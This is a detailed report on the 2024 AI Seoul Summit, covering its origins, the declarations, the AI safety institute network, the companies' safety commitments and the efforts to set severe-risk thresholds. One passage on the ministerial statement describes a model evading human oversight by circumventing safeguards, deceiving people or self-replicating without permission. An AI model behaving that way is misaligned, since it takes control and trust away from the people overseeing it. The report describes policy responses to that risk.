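# The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: how South Korea and the UK delivered it

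## What South Korea promised at Bletchley Park, and how the plan grew

The AI Seoul Summit was a two-day international meeting on artificial intelligence that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. It was the second in a series that the UK had started at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. At Bletchley, South Korea had agreed only to a "mini virtual summit".

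The Bletchley meeting, officially the AI Safety Summit, brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it they warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and base their policies on it, while accepting that national approaches would differ. On the second day, the governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by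 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. The UK also presented its new AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks.

### The wording of the pledge

The UK announced South Korea's promise on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. In a press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, the UK government said that South Korea would "co-host a mini virtual summit on AI in the next 6 months" and that the next "in-person Summit" would follow in France "a year from now". The Declaration contains neither promise, so the evidence for the co-hosting pledge is the press release and the statements that repeated it. The Declaration's signatories referred to "future international AI Safety Summits" and looked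 forward to "meeting again in 2024", without specifying a host, format or month.

The press release said that South Korea would co-host a mini virtual summit in the next 6 months. "Co-host" meant that South Korea would share the job. The press release did not name the other host, but Korean officials named the UK within a week. "Mini" was never defined. "Virtual" meant a meeting by video link, in contrast to France's "in-person" event. "In the next 6 months", counted from 1 November 2023, set a deadline of 1 May 2024.

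Accounts of the plan differed from the first day. Reuters, in a dispatch published by The Korea Times as *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), reported that South Korea would host "the next global AI Safety Summit", without calling it "mini" or "virtual". South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT described a smaller event in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023): a teleconference that would serve as "an interim review" of the follow-up to Bletchley and prepare the agenda of "the second summit", by which it meant the French one. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, had given the same account at a briefing the day before, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* also distinguished the "mini-virtual summit" from "the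 next AI Safety Summit".

The two governments also sometimes described a larger event than the one pledged. In the same ministry account, Lee spoke of South Korea "hosting the next AI Safety Summit". The UK government repeated the pledge word for word near the end of its Chair's Summary, but elsewhere in that document it referred to "forthcoming AI Safety Summits by the Republic of Korea and France". Participants had given those summits more to discuss than a short video call could easily cover. They had agreed to take their more ambitious ideas there, including turning voluntary company commitments into law and requiring proof that a model is safe before its release.

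Paul Scully, the UK's technology minister, repeated the promise to Parliament on 9 November, including the six-month deadline, in a statement recorded in the Lords as *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK then signed a wide-ranging partnership agreement in London on 22 November, a date given by The Asia Business Daily. The agreement, the UK government's *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), included "co-hosting a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit". It adds "Safety" to the summit's title and gives no deadline.

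### What South Korea wanted from hosting

Lee said at his November briefing that South Korea, as co-host, would try to become "the center of international discussions on AI norms". His ministry presented the hosting role as recognition of the country's strength in very large AI models. It reported many requests for meetings at Bletchley and said that several governments had urged South Korea to find further agenda items for the next summit. Lee proposed the development of low-power AI chips to cut AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, a topic that also suited a country with a large semiconductor industry. He also promised to study safety testing and the creation of a safety research institute. The Korean delegation told its counterparts that it favoured minimal regulation, to avoid hindering the industry's growth.

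Yoon first called for international digital rules in a speech in New York in September 2022, and did so again in Paris in June 2023. In September 2023 his government issued a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter based on the principles of freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters on the eve of the summit that hosting it showed that the world recognized these initiatives and Korean companies' technical strength. At the same briefing Park Sang-wook, Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology, said he expected the summit to help South Korea become an "AI G3 country", one of the world's three leading nations in AI. Both statements appear in *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article on the Korean web portal Daum.

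Officials made these claims to their home press, and the claims are better evidence of Seoul's ambitions than of what hosting could achieve. But they do suggest that Seoul had little reason to keep the event small, since a single teleconference seems unlikely to have served such large aims.

### From a video meeting to two days in May

The two governments announced the dates on 12 April 2024 (Verdict, 2024). By then the plan had grown to two days. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) describes a virtual leaders' session under Yoon and Sunak on 21 May and an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul on 22 May. Company executives would join the leaders to report on how their companies were keeping the safety commitments made at Bletchley. The first version of Bengio's scientific report would come out alongside the summit. The UK had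 appointed Imran Shafi, director of AI policy at its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, to work on the preparations.

The Korean presidential office added a third element, the AI Global Forum, according to *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held* in The Asia Business Daily. The forum was a conference for officials, companies and academics on 22 May. Yoon had proposed such a forum at the UN General Assembly in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. So the plan grew partly because South Korea combined what it had taken on at Bletchley with a forum it was already planning.

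South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hosted the ministers' session, while South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised the AI Global Forum, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. South Korea's foreign minister also hosted the welcome reception on 21 May, according to the UK government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

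The French summit was also slipping. The Bletchley timetable had set it for "a year from now", which pointed to November 2024. In its April announcement, the UK government said only that France would host a summit "over the next 12 months", although The Asia Business Daily still expected it at the end of the year. By 29 April, Reuters was reporting that France had postponed the meeting to 2025, in a story that Daily Sabah ran as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives the eventual dates as 10 and 11 February 2025.

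The postponement made the Korean event more important. South Korea had agreed to host a stopgap between two full summits a year apart, but it became the only summit of the series in 2024. Without it, the Bletchley signatories would not have fulfilled their hope of "meeting again in 2024". Sunak had promised in November that the summits would take place every six months, but nearly nine months separated Seoul from Paris. On 20 May, a Korean presidential official still described the summits as roughly half-yearly, according to *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024).

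### Three priorities and a name without "Safety"

The event had three names in half a year. It began as the "mini virtual summit", South Korea's science ministry then called it the "AI Safety Meeting", and by April the hosts had settled on "AI Seoul Summit", according to The Asia Business Daily. The UK's April announcement does not explain why the word "Safety" was dropped. The trade publication TechInformed speculated in May that the organisers might have wanted a broader scope, or that the name "AI Summit" might already have belonged to an event at London Tech Week.

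For the wider agenda, by contrast, there are official reasons. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists three priorities:

- safety, which meant reaffirming the commitment to AI safety and developing a roadmap for it
- innovation, which meant stressing the importance of promoting it within AI development
- inclusivity, which meant the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits

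Wang explained on 20 May that Bletchley had concentrated on safety, while the new agenda would let participants discuss "not only the risks posed by AI but also its positive aspects", as Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. Yoon and Sunak wrote in a joint newspaper article that "significant gaps still remain" in the global governance of AI and that the summit would help address them. Song Sang-hoon, a science ministry official, said that South Korea would present the three goals to the world, "expanding beyond AI safety alone", according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

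Park said that under innovation, the leaders would discuss a free and open environment for AI development, and under inclusivity, the gaps in access to AI between social classes and between countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon tied innovation to economic growth and climate change, and inclusivity to people's access to AI regardless of where they live or what they earn.

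Both governments had shown interest in innovation and inclusivity before the two subjects were added. Yoon's Digital Bill of Rights included safety and innovation among its five principles, along with solidarity, which is close to inclusivity. At Bletchley, one of the UK's five objectives had been to show how safe development would let AI be "used for good globally", and participants had raised the position of developing countries and the unequal spread of benefits. But British announcements put safety first and presented the other two subjects as further talks, while Korean officials advertised the expansion as their contribution. The argument from balance explains why governments might want to discuss all three subjects somewhere, but it is a weaker reason to discuss them at a summit that had begun with safety alone, and critics soon made that point.

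### The pledge against the event

| Term of the pledge | What took place |
|---|---|
| Co-host | South Korea and the UK co-hosted the summit, and one Korean and one British chair led each session. |
| Mini | The timetable gave the leaders 90 minutes and the ministers 3 hours 20 minutes. The AI Global Forum ran all day beside the ministers' session. |
| Virtual | The leaders met online. The ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. |
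| Within six months | The summit opened on 21 May 2024, 20 days after the deadline of 1 May. |

South Korea kept the first term in full and also held the AI Global Forum as its own event. Whether the summit was "mini" is harder to judge because nobody had said how small it should be. The formal sessions lasted less than five hours, which is short for a summit, and the label was still in use in April, when Reuters wrote that the organisers had always billed the event as a "mini summit". But the event also included a ministers' meeting in Seoul and a public conference, neither of which the November plan had mentioned.

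Only the first day was virtual. Ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day, although under the plan in the press release of 1 November, only France was to host an in-person meeting. South Korea therefore provided more than it had pledged.

The summit opened 12 days late even if the six months are counted from 9 November, when Scully repeated the phrase "in the next 6 months" to Parliament. South Korea's science ministry had used a looser phrase, a teleconference "six months from now", and late May is close enough to that. The UK government gave no reason for the dates when it announced them. It said the talks came at "a critical time for the technology", with more capable models due during 2024, but that would have applied equally to a meeting in April.

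## The leaders' session, the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent

Yoon and Sunak co-chaired the online leaders' session on 21 May 2024. It ran from 8:30 to 10:12 p.m. in Japan, which shares Seoul's time zone, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. It began at 12:30 p.m. in London and 7:30 a.m. in Washington.

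### Who joined the session

Government accounts confirm some of the names. The Canadian Prime Minister's office reported that Justin Trudeau took part virtually. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) that Wong would also take part virtually, at the invitation of both hosts. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan sent a video message, published as *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (2024), in which he regretted being unable to join "in real time".

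The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* has the fullest list of participants from the other countries. It names Vice President Kamala Harris for the United States, President Emmanuel Macron for France, Chancellor Olaf Scholz for Germany, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni for Italy and Vice-President Věra Jourová for the EU. It also lists Kishida without mentioning his video message, so it does not prove that everyone named was on the call. It names no one for Australia, although Australia signed both texts the leaders adopted. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not take part.

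Two heads of international bodies joined: António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mathias Cormann of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies. Eleven private-sector organisations took part as well, a number that the Korea Herald gave in *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), an article carried by Daum. The Asia Business Daily's list also has eleven names:

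- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Elon Musk of xAI
- Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics and Lee Hae-jin of Naver, the Korean internet company
- Brad Smith of Microsoft, Nick Clegg of Meta, David Zapolsky of Amazon and Anna Makanju of OpenAI
- Eric Schmidt, for the Schmidt Foundation

The leaders' session had 24 participants: ten countries, the EU, two international bodies and eleven private organisations. If all had spoken, each would have had a little over four minutes. That is enough time for prepared statements but hardly enough for bargaining, so officials had presumably settled the texts beforehand.

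### What Yoon, Sunak and Guterres argued

Yoon described the summit as a chance to bring existing efforts together, including the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and the G7's work on guidelines for developers. He argued that AI had to be safe to protect society's well-being and preserve democracy, and gave deepfakes as an example of the danger. But he also wanted "free and open research and development". His most specific announcement was that South Korea would set up its own AI safety institute, to serve as "a node of the global network".

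In closing, Yoon said the Seoul Declaration was a summit-level agreement, while the one at Bletchley had been ministerial, The Asia Business Daily reported. That is fair for most of the signatories, although vice-presidents represented the United States and the EU. Far fewer countries agreed to the Seoul Declaration, ten compared with 28 at Bletchley.

Sunak's argument is recorded mainly in statements the British government issued that day. "To get the upside we must ensure it's safe", he said of AI in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. He presented the network as the next step after the UK's own institute, which other countries had since copied.

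Guterres wanted something larger. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's remarks to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he warned that developers were still releasing AI systems "with little oversight or accountability" and that the world could "sleepwalk into a dystopian future" in which a few people controlled AI's power. He called for "universal guardrails" and set out four priorities from the advisory body on AI that he had created in 2023:

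- an international scientific panel on AI
- regular dialogue to connect national, regional and industry initiatives
- common ethical and technical standards, which he considered especially important for start-ups in developing countries
- money to help developing countries build capacity, above all computing power

He also welcomed the idea of a small UN office to coordinate this work. His programme is compatible with Sunak's, but it centres on a UN process that would give every state a voice, whereas Sunak's centres on a network of institutes, which gives most influence to the countries that already have the money and staff to test frontier models.

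The Korea Herald also reported what two of the business leaders said, based on their companies' accounts. Samsung's chairman promised to cooperate on international standards. Naver's founder warned that a handful of dominant models could shape how future generations see their history and culture, and offered to help countries build "sovereign AI". His argument was about inclusivity, but it also suited Naver, which competes with American developers in South Korea.

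### The Seoul Declaration

The leaders adopted two texts. The main one, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), has nine paragraphs and 11 signatories: the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and three Asia-Pacific states (Australia, Singapore and South Korea).

In the opening paragraphs, the signatories affirmed their commitment to cooperation and described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". This made the hosts' three priorities agreed policy. The signatories did not rank the goals or say what to do when two of them conflict, as when a safety test delays a useful product. They also wrote of a "broad range of risks" from AI and did not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm.

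Paragraphs 3 and 6 concern rules. The signatories recognised the importance of "interoperability" between national frameworks, meaning that countries' rules may differ as long as they don't place contradictory demands on developers. They favoured a "risk-based approach", with stricter treatment for more dangerous uses. They continued their support for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, guidelines for developers of advanced AI that the G7 drew up under Japan's presidency in 2023. They also advocated policies that promote linguistic, cultural and gender diversity and environmentally sustainable technology. None of this required any signatory to pass or change a law.

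In paragraph 4 the signatories supported efforts to "create or expand" AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and said they would "strive to promote" cooperation among them. This part of the Declaration has the clearest practical consequences, and the annexed Statement of Intent develops it.

In paragraphs 5 and 7, the signatories called for cooperation to protect democracy and human rights and to narrow digital divides within and between countries. They also wrote that they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. This is the only place in the Declaration where they used "we will" to describe their own future conduct. Elsewhere they recognised, supported, called for, advocated or aimed. They did not say which stakeholders or which discussions they meant, so there is no clear way to check whether they kept this promise.

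In the last two paragraphs, the signatories aimed to strengthen AI governance through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, and looked forward to a "third gathering" in France. They welcomed the General Assembly resolution initiated by the United States and the talks on a Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement due that September. They said they were awaiting the final report of Guterres's advisory body, but did not endorse the scientific panel, the UN office or the funding he had asked for an hour or so earlier. They did not mention the second resolution he had raised, a Chinese proposal on capacity building.

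### The Statement of Intent

The same 11 signatories agreed to the annex, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). It is narrower than the Declaration and more concrete about what governments might do together, and the wording of its clauses shows how far the signatories were willing to bind themselves.

| Clause | Subject | Operative words |
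|---|---|---|
| 1 | International coordination on the science of AI safety | "affirm the importance" |
| 2 | The creation and expansion of safety institutes and similar bodies | "commend" |
| 2.1 | A reliable and reproducible body of evidence for policy | "acknowledge the need" |
| 2.2 | Shared scientific assessments as a guide to national policies | "affirm our intention", "where appropriate" |
| 2.3 | Compatible technical methods | "shared intent to take steps toward", "endeavouring to promote" |
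| 2.4 | Information about models, monitoring of incidents, joint evaluations, shared technical resources | "may include", "as appropriate" |
| 2.5 | Joint priorities, progress reports and international standards | "intend to coordinate" |
| 3 | An international network | "shared ambition to develop" |

The first three clauses in the table only express approval. Clause 2.2 goes further, stating that the signatories intended to use common assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report", the study led by Bengio, to guide and align their policies. The words "where appropriate" let each government decide when to do so.

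Clause 2.3 concerns the compatibility of safety testing methods. A model's score on a safety test depends on how the testers phrase their questions, how many attempts they allow, which tools the model can use and how they mark the answers. Two institutes can therefore examine the same model and reach different conclusions. With compatible methods, each could rely on the other's results instead of repeating every test. The signatories shared an intent to take steps towards a common understanding, including endeavouring to promote compatibility, but did not promise to adopt compatible methods.

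Clause 2.4 covers the most sensitive activities, which are sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitoring harms and safety incidents. Such information can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers, which may be why the clause has the loosest wording of all. The steps "may include" these activities, and governments would share information about models only "as appropriate", so a government that shared nothing would not break any promise.

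Clause 3 sets out a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners". The signatories did not say who the partners were, when the network would begin, who would run it or who would pay for it. The UK government used firmer terms in its press release. It said that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", and that this "will include" the sharing of information about models, which the signatories had described only as a possibility.

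The wording was vague partly out of caution and partly because several signatories had no institute to put into a network. In October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something like one: the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. All seven had signed in Seoul, but so had South Korea, Australia, Germany and Italy. Funding for the existing bodies also varied widely. The UK had given its institute £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so they could test a model but could not order a company to withdraw it.

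### From "shared ambition" to a network

*Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) reports that on the first day of the summit Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, published a strategy for the American institute and announced plans to bring its counterparts together in San Francisco later that year. The meeting took place in November 2024, six months after the Statement of Intent, and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

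The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. All but Kenya, the only African member, had signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had also signed but did not become members in their own right, though both belong to the EU.

The members soon began to test models together. For the San Francisco meeting, experts from the United States, the UK and Singapore led a trial on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, to see how closely different institutes' results would agree. By 2025 the members had moved on to jointly testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

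South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, a week after the San Francisco meeting, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. Yoon had told the other leaders about the plan on 21 May. Six months before that, Lee Jong-ho had promised to study the idea.

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex noted the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British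 institute had already become the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 its parent standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", whereas the Seoul signatories had spoken of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity".

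The work has stayed close to clause 2.3. After San Diego, the members agreed on some basic principles, which the UK's AI Security Institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check performance in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. The members had not agreed on how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or on how much evaluators should disclose when details of a test could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

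In 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed its first guidance document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and ways to draw out a model's full abilities. Canada's institute argued for disclosing as much as possible, except for material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. The members planned to address AI agents next.

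More than two years after the Seoul summit, the network exists, and its members have made real progress on common methods. There is much less public evidence that they exchange information about particular models or incidents, the part of clause 2.4 that would matter most in an emergency, although governments could be doing so in private. A further edition of Bengio's report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026.

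### The companies' commitments

The leaders also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments had announced earlier that day. The 16 companies that signed included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the French summit. The full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess their frontier models before release, set severe-risk thresholds, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.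 The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Ministers took up that role the next day. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, twelve of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had failed to honour the commitment, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). Of these eight, IBM had published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on devices, as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*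 records. The twelve published frameworks scored poorly in Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Zhang and colleagues. Several companies published fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

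## The ministers' day, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the AI Global Forum

On the afternoon of 22 May, a day after the companies promised to set severe-risk thresholds for their own models, ministers discussed what governments should do about the same risks. Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, co-chaired the session at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a state research institute in Seoul. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, 22 people from universities, civil society and companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Samsung Electronics joined the government delegations.

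The UK government's official programme split the session in two. In the first half, on AI safety, participants were to present the work of their national safety institutes and discuss the risks of current and near-future frontier models. The second half was titled "approach for sustainability and resilience". The organisers used "sustainability" to cover more than the environment, arguing that AI's technical and industrial progress could last only if governments protected society from its worst effects. They listed energy and environmental threats, disruption to jobs, mass-produced misinformation and disinformation, and bias. South Korea had an interest in addressing the energy and environmental threats. At Bletchley, Lee had proposed work on low-power AI chips, and his ministry planned to promote them again in Seoul, The Asia Business Daily reported.

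### What ministers agreed on safety

Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, whose full text is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement's 19 paragraphs are divided into a preamble, a part for each of the hosts' three priorities, and a "way forward". The safety part begins with "the full spectrum of AI risks" but mostly concerns severe risks from frontier AI, two of which the ministers described.

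One is that a model could "meaningfully assist" people outside government in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. "Meaningfully" matters because textbooks and search engines already offer some help, so the test is how much further an attacker would get with the model than without it. Ministers did not say how much further would be too far. The clause covers only "non-state actors", which leaves out states' own weapons programmes, although ministers affirmed the importance of the treaties that ban such weapons.

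The other severe risk is that a model could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do this, whereas for weapons they mentioned only capability. The distinction makes sense because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its own tendencies, while the ability to deceive overseers is dangerous mainly if the model is inclined to use it. Ministers also acknowledged that they needed more data on the risks of highly capable AI agents.

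The ministers recognised three roles for governments: setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, promoting "credible external evaluations" (tests by someone other than the developer), and helping to identify severe-risk thresholds. They spoke only of "promoting" such tests, and only for models that could pose severe risks and were built by developers in their own jurisdictions. A government could meet that standard by encouraging voluntary testing, and most of the 27 countries had no frontier developer.

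The criteria for judging a model's risk are more useful. They include:

- its capabilities, limitations and propensities
- its safeguards, and how well these withstand deliberate attack
- its foreseeable uses and misuses
- the context of its deployment, including any larger system that contains it
- its reach

On this view, a model's risk depends partly on how it is released. The same model can be fairly safe behind a company's filters and much more dangerous once anyone can download it and remove the filters. But the ministers did not weight the criteria and said only that an assessment "may include" them.

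They also planned to share good practice and test data through their safety institutes "as appropriate", and to work together on testing guidelines. This extended the leaders' idea of a network to a wider group of countries. They also said that testing methods should take account of the world's cultural and linguistic diversity, a point the leaders had not made in the Statement of Intent.

### Innovation and inclusivity

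On innovation, ministers supported the use of AI in public services and in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They said they were "committed" to making AI resources easier to obtain for small firms, start-ups, universities and individuals, while protecting intellectual property. They also encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource use, citing low-power AI chips and environmentally friendly data centres as examples. Lee's proposal from Bletchley was therefore in an international text within seven months, a clear case of South Korea using its position as host to shape the agenda.

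On inclusivity, the ministers committed to promoting AI education and digital literacy, and to supporting advances in AI that could help with problems such as climate change, disease and food insecurity. They saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries and encouraged those countries to take part in international discussions.

The word "committed" appears only in these two parts of the statement. On safety, where governments might have had to constrain companies or reveal sensitive information, ministers "recognised", "acknowledged" and "planned". But the stronger word bound them to little. They attached no money, targets or dates to the commitments on innovation and inclusivity, so it would be hard to show that any of the 27 had broken them.

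### The promise on severe-risk thresholds

The statement's most testable promise is in paragraph W3. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do both "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit in February 2025.

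That gave them a little under nine months. They put no organisation in charge and provided no budget. They hoped to have proposals by the deadline, not agreed thresholds, and described even the proposals as an "ambition".

The British government described the agreement in firmer terms. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The next day, the junior minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds". Donelan said that each company would decide the level of risk beyond which it would not release a model, while governments would decide where risks become severe. A shared government definition of severe risk would have helped outsiders judge whether a company had set its own threshold too high.

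Anyone drawing such a line must first choose what to measure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main types:

- A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.
- A capability threshold combines something a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
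- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A training compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model.

Governments had already used the last type. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both used training compute to single out models for extra scrutiny. The US government rescinded the order in January 2025. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that it should not be the only test of whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The existing compute thresholds therefore did not achieve what ministers had set out to do in Seoul.

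The OECD did the most visible work on the question. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, two months after the summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* (2024). That autumn, Schuett and colleagues, three of whom worked for the OECD, invited 379 experts to rate how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Most respondents wanted several types of threshold, which outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and wanted neither companies nor governments to set them alone. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. The survey probably overstates support for thresholds, because the researchers did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate and acknowledged that their questions might have implied they were.

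That doubt came up when the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. Participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense where danger rises sharply above a certain point, and questioned whether AI risks always rise that way. The OECD (2025) recorded that some also separated how risky a model is, which can in principle be measured, from how much risk people should accept, which is a value judgement that testing a model cannot settle.

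Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in February 2025, when they published threshold recommendations after two workshops with people from companies, government and civil society. They advised leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty and judging any increase in risk against a suitable baseline. Between their first draft in November and the final paper, they widened the scope from malicious uses of AI to harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. The change suggests that 27 governments would have found it hard to agree even on which harms to count as severe.

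On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour public session near Paris on thresholds. The announcement, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the Seoul "ambition", but the agenda consisted of panel discussions and included no government proposal. The same day, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, published its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which outlined the types of threshold that others had suggested.

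Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries explained at the session how they set numerical limits. Others replied that the probability of harm from AI is very hard to estimate because AI systems change constantly, have little accident history and can serve almost any purpose. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry had also been young when it began to discuss thresholds. Participants also pointed out that AI developers often set thresholds for cyberattacks, which ministers in Seoul had not named as a severe risk. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* ends its account with open questions about how to measure risk, build consensus and respond when a model crosses a threshold. It says the discussions had "started this urgent process", though the Seoul signatories had hoped to have proposals ready by then.

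The signatories do not appear to have agreed on a proposal before the French summit. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues considered it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". Companies were still setting their own thresholds in 2026.

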